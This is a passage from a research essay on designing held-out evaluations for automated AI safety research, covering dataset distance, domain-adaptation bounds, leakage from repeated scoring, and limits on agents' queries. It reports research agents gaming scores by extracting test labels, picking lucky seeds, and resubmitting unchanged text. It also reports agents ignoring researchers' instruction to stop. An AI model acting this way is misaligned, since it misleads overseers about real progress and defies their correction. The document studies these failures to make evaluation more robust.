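Chen and colleagues tested a larger model on the hidden benchmark, but results on that benchmark had already informed the choice of method, so only the model was new. The Petri audits of the larger models came closer to testing new models on a new test, and the trained models still scored as safer than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

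## How far the held-out set should lie from the development set

Researchers who hold out an attack or a task must also choose how much it should differ from the development data. A near set, such as unused prompts from a development benchmark, isolates overfitting because only the items have changed. A clearly lower score means that the method had adapted to the particular items in the development set. But the same shortcuts work on both sets. If every harmful prompt in a benchmark opens with the same phrase, a model that refuses any prompt with that phrase will do just as well on the unused prompts. Fomin classed 28% to 44% of the top features in the attack classifiers, depending on the language model, as shortcuts tied to particular datasets. Such shortcuts would still work on new prompts from those datasets.

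A far set, such as a free-form conversation with an AI auditor, removes most of these shortcuts and tests how broadly a method works. But a low score on it could mean that the method is narrow, that the far set is harder, or that the set measures a different problem.

Chen and colleagues required each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the development benchmarks, in a different domain or in new scenarios, so that it would not measure a different problem. For example, a model may lie because a user pressures it or because its instructions tell it to, and a method that reduces lying under pressure could fail a test of instructed lying. They required a starting score of at least 0.05 for a similar reason, since a score near zero may mean that the model lacks an ability rather than that it misbehaves.

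Another way to test whether difficulty explains safety failures on changed prompts is to make the same change to ordinary tasks. In *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), transforming prompts without changing their meaning moved scores on ordinary tasks by at most four percentage points but sharply raised the rate of safety failures. Difficulty alone therefore probably doesn't explain the failures.

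### Five distances

Held-out sets can be put in a rough order by how much they change:

| Held-out set | Example | What it still shares with the development set |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh items | Unused questions from a development benchmark | Everything except the items |
| New scenarios | Other text-adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, for power seeking | Format, scoring and style |
| New dataset | SummEdits, which tests whether summaries match their sources, for hallucination | The failure, and often the format |
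| New format | InjecAgent, which tests agents that use tools, for prompt injection | The failure |
| Free-form audit | Petri, for all ten failures | The failure |

Chen and colleagues sorted their ten hidden benchmarks by whether they changed the scenario, domain or format. Two changed only the scenario (power seeking and privacy violation), six changed the domain, and two changed both domain and format (prompt injection and social bias). None consisted only of new items.

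These labels are coarse. The hidden benchmark for sycophancy is labelled a change of domain, but the user also pushes back over several turns. The hidden benchmark for reward hacking has the same label, though it replaces questions about scoring rules with choices in a text adventure.

### Searches against a single benchmark

To find out whether the variety of development benchmarks was what made the methods generalize, Chen and colleagues ran further searches against one benchmark at a time. The prompt-injection search whose winner failed on two other benchmarks was one of these. The researchers also scored that winner on InjecAgent, and the full results were:

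| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (optimized) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the two Tensor Trust results that the method had fitted surface features of one benchmark. The InjecAgent result, which they chart but do not discuss, complicates that conclusion. InjecAgent's format differs from that of the benchmark the method was built for, yet the method did almost as well on it. One possible reason is that Open-Prompt-Injection and InjecAgent both hide an instruction inside data the model processes, whereas a Tensor Trust player types the attack directly. If so, the method is limited to one kind of attack rather than to one format.

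InjecAgent was also the hidden benchmark in the main prompt-injection search. A method that made no real progress on Tensor Trust would therefore have passed the held-out test the study relied on.

The jailbreak experiment was larger, with three teams of eight agents. One team optimized for HarmBench, one for JailbreakBench and one for StrongREJECT. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453, of which 405 passed the checks on capability and over-refusal. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team.

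Almost none of this carried over when the researchers tested each team's winner on the three other scores in the jailbreak suite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero for every team, with one score rising and two falling.

That average is hard to interpret because one of the three scores measures over-refusal, not resistance to jailbreaks. According to the web version by Chen and colleagues, it is the share of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts that the model answers. Still, two of the three scores fell for each winner, so each must have done worse than the untrained model on at least one unseen jailbreak benchmark.

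All three benchmarks consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, so they look much more alike than Open-Prompt-Injection and InjecAgent do. Apparent similarity between two benchmarks is evidently a poor guide to whether a method will transfer between them. Chen and colleagues likewise found it hard to predict how strongly methods would transfer, and they advise optimizing for as many benchmarks as possible. But a benchmark used in the search can no longer serve as held-out data. For some failures, Chen and colleagues couldn't find a separate benchmark to hold out, so they had to split one in two.

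### Petri audits by leaderboard rank

The Petri audits were the study's farthest test from the development set. For each failure, the auditor was given a description of the mechanism and told to invent a new scenario rather than reuse a known template. A judge rated the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the least safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. In audits of one, three and five turns, the chosen methods made the small models safer than their untrained versions for almost every combination of failure and audit length.

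Chen and colleagues also tested whether a higher development score predicts a better audit. For deception and prompt injection, they ranked all the methods that had passed the capability gate with a score above zero. They picked four from different points in each ranking and ran 100 three-turn audits on each:

| Rank by development score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
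| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top (the reported method) | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The median method achieved most of the improvement that the top method did. For prompt injection, the median method gained 6.2 points over the untrained model and the top method gained 6.6. For deception, the top method was not clearly better than the median one, since their 95% intervals (5.65 ± 0.61 and 5.42 ± 0.64) overlap almost entirely. The lowest-ranked deception method made the model less safe than no training, despite its positive development score.

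Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the flattening. There may be a limit to what can be learned from the development benchmarks, beyond which further gains on them no longer affect the audit. The small models may already be about as safe as 30 minutes of training can make them. Or the audit score may improve with the logarithm of the development score, which would look like flattening on a linear axis. They caution that four methods on each of two failures are too few to show which explanation is right, or even whether the gains flatten. Overfitting is a fourth possibility, since the top methods may owe part of their lead over the median to luck or to quirks of the scored items, neither of which would help them in an audit.

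A separate experiment by Chen and colleagues is evidence that models had not reached their limit, at least on power seeking. They ran a search in which a judge admitted only unusual methods. The best method from this search matched the ordinary search's best development score of 41% but was far safer in the Petri audit. On sycophancy, the same restriction raised the best development score from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the audit than the ordinary search's winner and only slightly better than the untrained model. In both cases, the development score did not show which method would do better in the audit.

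The audits also show that scores on a distant held-out set are hard to interpret. The best methods closed roughly 80% of the development headroom on both deception and prompt injection. If 1 is the best possible Petri score, the reported method closed 86% of the audit headroom for prompt injection (6.6 of 7.7 points) but only 28% for deception (1.8 of 6.5 points). The deception method may be narrow, or the deception audit may be harder because a single lie anywhere in three turns sets the score. The audit alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

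### A bound from domain adaptation

Learning theory describes the same trade-off formally. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new distribution. Let S be the source distribution, which here is the population behind the development set, and let T be the target distribution behind the held-out set. For any classifier h in a class H,

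ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on S and T. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the error rates on S and T that any single classifier in H achieves. The target error is therefore at most the source error, plus a penalty for the distance between the distributions, plus a penalty if no classifier in H can do well on both.

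The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ:

1. On T, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on T at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on S.
3. On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. If the source error is 0.10, half the divergence is 0.15 and λ is 0.05, the target error is at most 0.30.

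When the held-out set is near the development set, d is small, so good performance on S guarantees good performance on T. The guarantee weakens as the sets move further apart and d grows. The λ term is large when the held-out set is too hard or conflicts with the development set. The bound's source error is the error on fresh development items, so the bound covers only the D* − H part of the held-out gap.

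In automated safety research, each term in the bound is hard to measure. Researchers can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source items from target items. If the classifier mislabels 5% of each, half the divergence is about 0.9, so the bound allows almost any target error.

Safety datasets are often easy to tell apart. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a classifier distinguished the training prompts from those in three safety benchmarks with an AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, compared with 0.503 for two halves of the training data. The training method still worked on those benchmarks, so a large divergence does not mean that transfer will fail, although it does remove the guarantee of transfer. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, but the rate of harmful responses in that category fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

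Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the bound:

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of items from each distribution, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class H is. The benchmarks chosen by Chen and colleagues average about 200 items. With 200 items, 95% confidence and a VC dimension of only 10, far lower than a language model's, this term is about 3.1, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

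The λ term is harder to estimate, because it depends on the lowest error that any classifier in H could reach on both distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls such terms "nonestimable". *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) says that λ often makes the bound very loose, and replaces it with the difference between the correct labels under the two distributions. That difference is easier to relate to safety tests. For example, StrongREJECT's grader might count as harmful an answer that a development benchmark's grader counts as safe. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by having both graders mark the same answers.

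The theorem applies even less well to a free-form audit. Its bound assumes one fixed target distribution, but Petri's auditor chooses each message in response to the model's last reply, so each trained model faces somewhat different conversations.

### Several sets at graded distances

Since no formula gives the right distance, researchers could use several held-out sets at increasing distances from the development set and see where the score drops. In the invented example below, three methods have the same development score. Each number is how much of the headroom a method closed.

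| | Overfitted | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fresh items | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| New scenarios | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| New dataset | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| New format | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

With only the new dataset, the overfitted and narrow methods would look identical, at 0.40, but the fresh items distinguish them. The overfitted method loses 0.35 on fresh items and little more after that, so its remaining gain is modest but fairly general. The narrow method keeps almost all of its gain on fresh items and loses it when the dataset and format change.

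The prompt-injection experiment shows a weakness in this plan, because scores need not fall steadily with distance. The method would have looked broad if InjecAgent had been the only far set, and narrow if Tensor Trust had been. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found a similar inconsistency in a different technique, a training stage before the usual post-training. The effects of that stage generalized unevenly to behaviours that the researchers could not demonstrate explicitly. A panel therefore needs more than one set at each far distance.

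It may also be better to choose distant held-out sets by how they differ from the development set than by a single measure of distance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, does this with several datasets. One contains role-play jailbreaks close to the detectors' training data, one contains direct injections, and one contains injections hidden in documents. Another contains harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, to catch detectors that flag too much. A low score on one of these datasets points to a particular weakness.

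Even with a good panel, researchers cannot tell whether a far set is too hard if they score only the winning method on it. Scoring several quite different methods helps. If one does well, as the unusual method did in the power-seeking audit, the test is passable and the others' low scores are evidence about those methods. If all do badly, either the test or the methods could be the cause.

Near sets are often the easiest to add. When a full benchmark took too long to run, Chen and colleagues scored the agents on a sample of it, and the unused items could have served as a near set. Those items would also have helped explain the flattening in the Petri audits. If the top methods lost their lead over the median on the unused items, overfitting would be the likely cause. If they kept it, the lead would be real on those benchmarks, and its failure to carry over to the audit would need another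 explanation.

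## How repeated scoring leaks the held-out data

Unused items from a development benchmark stay useful as a held-out set only until the agent starts receiving scores on them. How quickly they then lose their value depends on how much each score reveals about the items and how the agent uses it.

### Reading a label from a score

Suppose an agent has to answer 200 yes/no questions, and a scorer returns only its overall accuracy. The agent submits a full set of answers and gets 61.0%. It then changes its answer to one question from yes to no, leaves the rest alone and resubmits. If accuracy rises to 61.5%, the correct answer is no, and if it falls to 60.5%, the correct answer is yes. Each further query can reveal another answer, so 201 queries reveal all 200.

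In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported that their agents had done this for the five test examples whose labels the agents were least certain of. The scorer returned PGR, which works as well as accuracy here because, for a given pair of models, PGR rises in proportion to accuracy. Learning five labels barely changes a score, but the same method works for any number of labels.

An agent can also learn faster by changing many answers at once. A score on 200 yes/no questions has 201 possible values, so each query yields at most log₂(201), or about 7.7 bits of information. The answers contain 200 bits, so the agent needs at least 27 queries. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) cites a classical result that the best strategy for n yes/no items takes a number of queries proportional to n / log n. An agent with a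 few hundred queries could therefore, in principle, learn every answer on a 200-item test.

Jailbreak benchmarks have no hidden labels to learn, since the right response to every prompt is to refuse. Repeated scoring instead leaks which training changes happen to suit these particular prompts and this grader. Submitting a trained model instead of a list of answers does not stop this slower leak.

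### Methods fixed in advance and methods chosen adaptively

The size of the leak depends on whether earlier scores influence later methods. Take first a list of k methods that someone wrote down before scoring any of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. For one method, the chance that the measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that this happens to at least one of the k methods is at most k times as large, or 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

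ε = √[ln(2k/δ) / 2n]

With 200 items and 95% confidence, ε is 9.6 percentage points for one method, 14.7 points for 150 methods and 18.2 points for 15,000. For k methods and n items, the error grows only as √(log k / n), so scoring many more methods increases it surprisingly little.

A method can count as fixed in advance even if an agent designed it by trial and error on other data. Chen and colleagues compared three methods per failure on each hidden benchmark, so k is 3. With 200 items, ε rises only from 9.6 to 10.9 points.

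Under adaptive reuse the formula no longer holds, because the choice of method then depends on the scored items. To repair the argument, one has to count every method that the agent could have ended up with. Each score has n + 1 possible values, so k scores can form up to (n + 1)^k different histories, and each history might lead to a different final method. Replacing k with (n + 1)^k in the formula gives

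ε = √[(k ln(n + 1) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

The number of queries is now outside the logarithm, and the error grows roughly as √(k/n) for k queries on n items. Doubling the number of items keeps the error roughly the same when the number of methods on a fixed list is squared, but with adaptive choices it only makes up for doubling the number of queries. For 150 adaptive queries on 200 items, the formula gives an error of 141 points, so it provides no guarantee.

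### A vote among random guesses

That formula is only an upper limit, but a simple attack shows that errors of order √(k/n) can really occur. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described the attack for machine-learning competitions. A slightly stronger version, with 150 queries on 200 yes/no questions, works as follows:

1. The agent submits 150 sets of answers, all chosen by coin flips.
2. If a set scores above 50%, its answers count as votes. If it scores below 50%, the opposite answers count as votes.
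3. The agent's final answer to each question is the one with more votes.

A random set of answers typically misses 50% by a little, and the average size of the miss is 1/√(2πn), or 2.8 points for 200 questions. Step 2 turns every miss into an advantage, so each vote is right about 52.8% of the time. One such vote is nearly worthless, but the agent has 150 of them. On any question, right votes lead wrong ones by 150 × 0.056 ≈ 8.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √150 ≈ 12.2. The right answer therefore wins with probability Φ(8.5 / 12.2) = Φ(0.69), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In general,

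apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(√[2k / (πn)])

Here that comes to about 75%. On new questions the same procedure gets 50%, because the earlier scores carry no information about them.

The best of the 150 sets alone would have scored only about 59%, so most of the inflation comes from combining them. When k is small compared with n, the apparent accuracy is close to 0.5 + √(k/n)/π, which matches the worst-case rate.

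The original version of the attack drops the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them, and would reach just under 70% with the same numbers. Blum and Hardt ran it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The combined submission's leaderboard score kept improving as they added submissions, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

The agent could have written all 150 sets in advance, so only the last step of this attack is adaptive. Feldman and colleagues point out that this step, weighting and combining submissions by their scores, is close to boosting, a standard way to combine weak models into a stronger one. An agent that tries 150 small changes and merges those that raised the score is doing something similar, perhaps without intending to exploit the test.

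Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced the same effect with an analysis that looks careful. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random yes/no label. Their simulated analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new ones. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the held-out examples both to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

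Questions with more possible answers leak less. Feldman and colleagues proved that with m equally likely answers, an attacker needs at least on the order of m times as many queries to inflate a score by the same amount. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries. Many safety benchmarks are small and record only a pass or a fail, so they lack the protection of a large test set and many possible answers. In practice, though, agents usually overfit much less than the worst case allows.

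### Thresholdout and the Ladder

One possible remedy is to have the scorer return less information. Fewer histories are then possible, so by the same counting argument the final method can depend less on the held-out items.

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, gives an agent free use of the development set but puts an algorithm between the agent and the held-out set. For each method the agent submits, the algorithm does the following:

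1. It computes the method's average score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the development score.
3. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the two scores agree, the agent learns only that they agree. Because most answers reveal so little, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the methods overfit. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much an output can depend on any single record. In the random-variable experiment, a threshold of 0.04 was enough to stop the overfitting. When the researchers made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

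Thresholdout is hard to apply to a small safety benchmark. For 150 queries, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their experiment and say that those in the proof are not meant for direct use. The algorithm also assumes that methods that haven't overfit will score similarly on the development and held-out sets. That is reasonable when the held-out set contains fresh items from the development benchmark. With an unseen attack family, nearly every method's score gap would exceed the threshold, and the budget would soon run out.

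The Ladder, from the paper of the same name by Blum and Hardt, needs no such similarity. It keeps a record of the best score so far and a step size η, and handles each new method in this way:

1. It scores the method on the held-out set.
2. If the score beats the record by more than η, it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of η, stores it as the new record and returns it.
3. Otherwise it returns the old record again.

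With a step of 0.05, the record can rise only about 20 times, however many methods the agent submits. This keeps the number of possible histories small. For a well-chosen step, the error in the best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the bound again depends on the number of queries, k, only through a logarithm. The drawbacks are that the error shrinks with the cube root of n rather than the square root, and that the agent gets no score for a method that fails to set a record.

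Because η is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step to s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new method and the current best. If two methods give different results on 40 of 200 prompts, s is about 0.45 and the step is about 3.2 points, so a rise from 75% to 77% would go unreported. This version has no proven guarantee, but it resisted the voting attack well. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder did little harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

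*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) followed *The Ladder* with a new attack on leaderboards and an improved algorithm that the attack damages less than earlier ones. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five agents that pool their results are effectively one participant with five accounts, so they should share a single Ladder.

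### One bit per query

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reduces the feedback further. Its version of the Ladder gives the agent a single bit, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far by any margin. The search ends after T queries or K improvements, whichever comes first, and the researchers must fix both limits before they start. The agents searched about as well with this feedback as with full scores.

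The bound for this version again comes from counting histories. Once the training data and the agent's random seeds are fixed, everything the agent does follows from the string of yes and no replies. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing for it to beat. By the time of improvement number j, the other j − 1 improvements can have fallen on any of the remaining T − 1 queries, so the number of possible strings is at most

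N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

Each string leads to one particular model, which can be defined without looking at the held-out data. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each of these models, and the formula for a fixed list applies to all of them together, with N_j in place of k:

ε_j = √[ln(2N_j / δ_j) / 2n]

Here δ_j is the share of the total error probability assigned to improvement j. In the paper's own example, there are 5,000 held-out items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, and each improvement gets a seventh of a 5% error probability. The first improvement has only one possible history, while the seventh has about 14 million. The table also gives the half-widths for 200 items, which is about the average size of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used:

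| Improvement | Possible histories | Half-width, n = 5,000 | Half-width, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points | 15.4 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 19.7 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 23.5 points |

With 50 queries on a benchmark of 200 items, the score for the seventh improvement is guaranteed only to within 23.5 points, which is too weak to be of much use. A model that refused 40% of jailbreaks before training can gain at most 60 points, and an error of 23.5 points is 39% of that. Guaranteeing the seventh score to within 5 points would take about 4,400 items. The number of queries matters less, since allowing 150 instead of 50 raises the margin of error only from 23.5 to 26.9 points.

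A sharper inequality for pass/fail data narrows the interval when the score is far from 50%. If the seventh improvement has a measured refusal rate of 90% on 200 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 98.5%. Both bounds apply to new items from the same source, so they cover only the D − D* part of the held-out gap.

A reply of "improved" may also be luck, because getting one more item right is enough to produce it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces REUSE, a method that replaces the current system only when the evidence for a real improvement is strong. REUSE counts how often the new system wins on the items where the two systems' results differ. It then calculates how likely that many wins would be if each were a coin flip, and promotes the new system only if this probability is below a limit. The limit becomes stricter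 with each round and each promotion, so that the total chance of any false promotion, over every possible history of decisions, stays below a chosen level such as 5%. The agent learns only which candidate, if any, REUSE promoted.

The limit is severe on a small benchmark. Suppose an agent submits one method per round, half of a 5% error probability goes to this test, and each new method differs from the current one on 40 of 200 prompts. In the first round, the new method must beat the current one on at least 29 of those 40 prompts, a net gain of 9 percentage points. In round 50, after three promotions, it must win on all 40, a gain of 20 percentage points.

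Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a larger problem, in which a language model revised a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds with up to eight candidates in each. They used 2,000 evaluation examples, repeated the search 30 times and checked every promotion on 50,000 separate examples. Promoting whichever candidate scored highest led to 75 false promotions, about 19% of the total. REUSE made none, and accuracy improved almost as much (7.02 points, against 7.04).

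This is good evidence that a strict test can prevent false promotions without slowing progress, at least with 2,000 examples. It is weaker evidence that the test has to account for adaptive choices, because a simpler rule that ignored adaptivity and divided the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also made no false promotions. Accuracy improved by only 2.35 points under the simpler rule, probably because REUSE is more lenient in the early rounds, when large gains are easier to find.

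### Leaks outside the scorer

All these guarantees assume that the agent learns about the held-out items only through the scorer's replies. If information reaches the agent another way, the number of queries understates the leak.

The agent's underlying model may have seen the benchmark during its own training. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* acknowledges that memorised validation data would bypass its limits on feedback, as would a downloaded model trained on overlapping data. For this reason, its agents had to train their ImageNet models from scratch. As evidence against memorisation, the paper notes that agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, but an agent with a partial memory of the data could also improve gradually. Data collected after the model's training cutoff would be a better safeguard, but most of the hidden benchmarks that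 Chen and colleagues used lacked this protection.

Agents can also pass information to each other. Wen and colleagues' agents shared findings and code, so a label that one had inferred could spread to the rest. Notes from earlier runs can also spread this information, so the query count has to include those runs. The sharing can be unintended, as in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), where one agent read another's unfinished solution through a version-control database that both runs used. The paper recommends giving each run a fresh copy of the code, without earlier logs, other agents' branches or test data on disk.

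Researchers can also leak information about the held-out data. Suppose the winning method in the invented jailbreak search does badly on the 500 suffix prompts. The researchers add a hint about suffixes to the agent's briefing, run the search again and test the new winner on the same 500 prompts. The agent never received a score on those prompts, but the hint gave it information about the result, so they are no longer a final set. Dwork and colleagues list a human analyst's decisions among the ways people reuse held-out data. Researchers can easily do this without noticing, because fixing an obvious fault in a search feels like ordinary maintenance.

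A finished paper may not show any of this. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two open-source AI scientist systems for four faults, including data leakage and choosing results after the fact, and found several. Logs and code revealed these faults far better than the final paper alone. A log of the agent's actions would still not include a researcher's change to the briefing unless the researchers recorded it, along with the results they had seen beforehand.

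*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples that were never used to compute a reported accuracy score. In automated research, that rule has to cover scores reported to the researchers as well as to the agents.

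## How many evaluations agents should be allowed

The worst-case bounds allow almost no adaptive queries on a benchmark of 200 items, yet research agents usually make hundreds. Wen and colleagues set no limit for their nine agents, which worked for 800 hours in total. Chen and colleagues set no explicit limit either. Training a method took about 30 minutes and a search lasted at most 48 hours, so their five agents could have trained at most about 480 methods. The agents proposed between 44 (for reward hacking) and 221 (for sycophancy), and roughly 150 for a typical failure. At Arcadia Impact, four to six agents made a couple of hundred scored submissions in about 16 hours, or one per agent every 20 to 30 minutes. In all three cases, time and computing power determined the number of queries, rather than the size of the test set.

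### Counting the queries of cooperating agents

If agents share their results, a limit on queries has to apply to the whole group. Otherwise, five agents with a limit of 30 queries each can base a new method on up to 150 pooled scores.

A human team once got around a limit on submissions in a similar way. The organisers of the ImageNet (2015) challenge, an image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week. They found that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions over about 24 weeks. Each account made roughly seven on average, fewer than the 48 that the rules allowed a single account in that time. According to the organisers, this let the team pick the best of many nearly identical solutions and use the test data to decide what to research next. They asked the team, which apologised, to stay out of the challenge for 12 months.

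Keeping agents apart would limit how many scores each method can depend on, but it helps only modestly. With 200 items, replies of only "improved" or "not improved", and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error is 26.9 percentage points if five agents share 150 queries. If each works alone with 30 queries and its own record, the margin is 22.5 points, which is still too wide to be useful. Isolation also slows the search. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a sycophancy search, the headroom closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although this compares only one run with the forum and one without. It therefore seems better to let agents share and to count their queries together.

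### What happens under a cap

Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions to limit reuse stopped their agents' exploits only when the cap was very tight, such as about 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of research. Under any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits. Wen and colleagues don't report how many exploits occurred at each cap, so 10 is only a rough guide.

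Looser caps failed partly because some exploits needed very few queries. Extracting the labels of five test examples, for instance, takes at most six queries, one for a starting score and one for each label. In the coding task, agents wrote and ran unit tests to find out which solutions were correct, which requires no queries. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers concluded that methods developed by agents should be tested on entirely held-out datasets.

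Picking the best random seed uses up queries. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method produces slightly different models with different seeds. In the most extreme case Wen and colleagues saw, an agent repeatedly submitted models trained with many seeds and built the next generation on the one that scored best.

The winning model may score higher partly because its seed produced a better model, and partly because its errors happened to fall outside the test set. Only the first advantage carries over to new data. Neither comes from the method, so another researcher who uses the same method with a new seed should expect a lower score. This matters for safety research, which usually aims to find methods that work on other models.

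The runs at Arcadia Impact show that agents can use much of their evaluation budget trying to get a lucky score. In the run where one agent optimised the "held-out" metric directly and another submitted near-duplicates, scores still rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought it had gone well. A more open-ended task went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence for a claim about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers and present it in a blog post, which a language model graded. They soon worked out that the grades were noisy, and all of them began resubmitting the same text in the hope of a new high score, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

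The researchers told the agents to stop and do better science, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. In a second run, with a different Claude model and no intervention, the agents behaved in much the same way. One agent returned to collecting data after a restart cleared its memory, then went back to trying to maximise the score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

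In the team's most successful run, the agents had to train a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive further training. The score was useless because the agents' first attempts already reached the maximum, so they built harder tests of their own and used those to improve their methods. They did so again when the team repeated the run. This is one task, but it suggests that a visible score with room to rise can distract agents from the research it is meant to measure.

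Agents with a small evaluation budget do not necessarily use it carefully. In the informal polygon-drawing project, Claude used 13 of its 20 submissions on different seeds. This is only an anecdote, but it fits what Wen and colleagues found.

Researchers can make seed picking pointless without limiting queries. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which describes a research agent for aerospace control problems, first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance. It credits an improvement only if the gain exceeds that variation by a set margin, then re-runs the top few candidates with new seeds. In a safety search, this would take extra training time but would expose a lucky training run. It would not catch a method that suits the particular test items, because the new runs use the same items.

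### Less feedback instead of fewer queries

Another approach is to let agents make many queries but give them less information in each reply. Rounding the scores is the mildest version, and it gives little protection. Blum and Hardt proved that their voting attack still works when every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about 7 percentage points on 200 items.

An evaluator can restrict feedback much further by replying only "improved" or "not improved". *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* compared this feedback with full scores on eight tasks, including census data, sentiment analysis, image classification, language modelling and reward modelling. A Claude agent repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it, with three runs for each task and each kind of feedback. On all eight tasks, the agents told only whether they had improved matched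 or slightly beat those given full scores, when tested on data that neither group had received feedback on.

The paper attributes this to agents mostly choosing between quite different strategies, such as different model architectures. The effects of these choices are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no result. If that is right, most of the detail in a full score is of little use to the search.

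The experiment gives less evidence that one-bit replies prevent overfitting, because agents that received full scores didn't noticeably overfit either. Agents did overfit severely in a separate test in the paper, in some cases with validation sets of only 200 to 1,000 items, but there they could read and train on the validation data. That test doesn't show what would happen if agents received only scores on a small set.

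The sets in the main experiment had at least 5,000 items, while an average benchmark from the study by Chen and colleagues had about 200. Suppose a new method is truly 3 points better than the current best, and the two give different results on 20% of items. With 5,000 items, the agent will almost certainly get the result "improved". With 200, it will get this result about four times in five, but it will also get it about one time in seven for a method that is 3 points worse. If a method sets a record by luck, its score will also be hard to beat, so the agent may then discard several real improvements without knowing why.

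An agent that gets only one-bit replies can still pick the luckiest seed by keeping the last model that was marked "improved". If it submits 20 equally good models, it will get that reply between three and four times on average, counting the first. But it can't tell how well the other models did, so it can't combine many slightly lucky ones in a voting attack.

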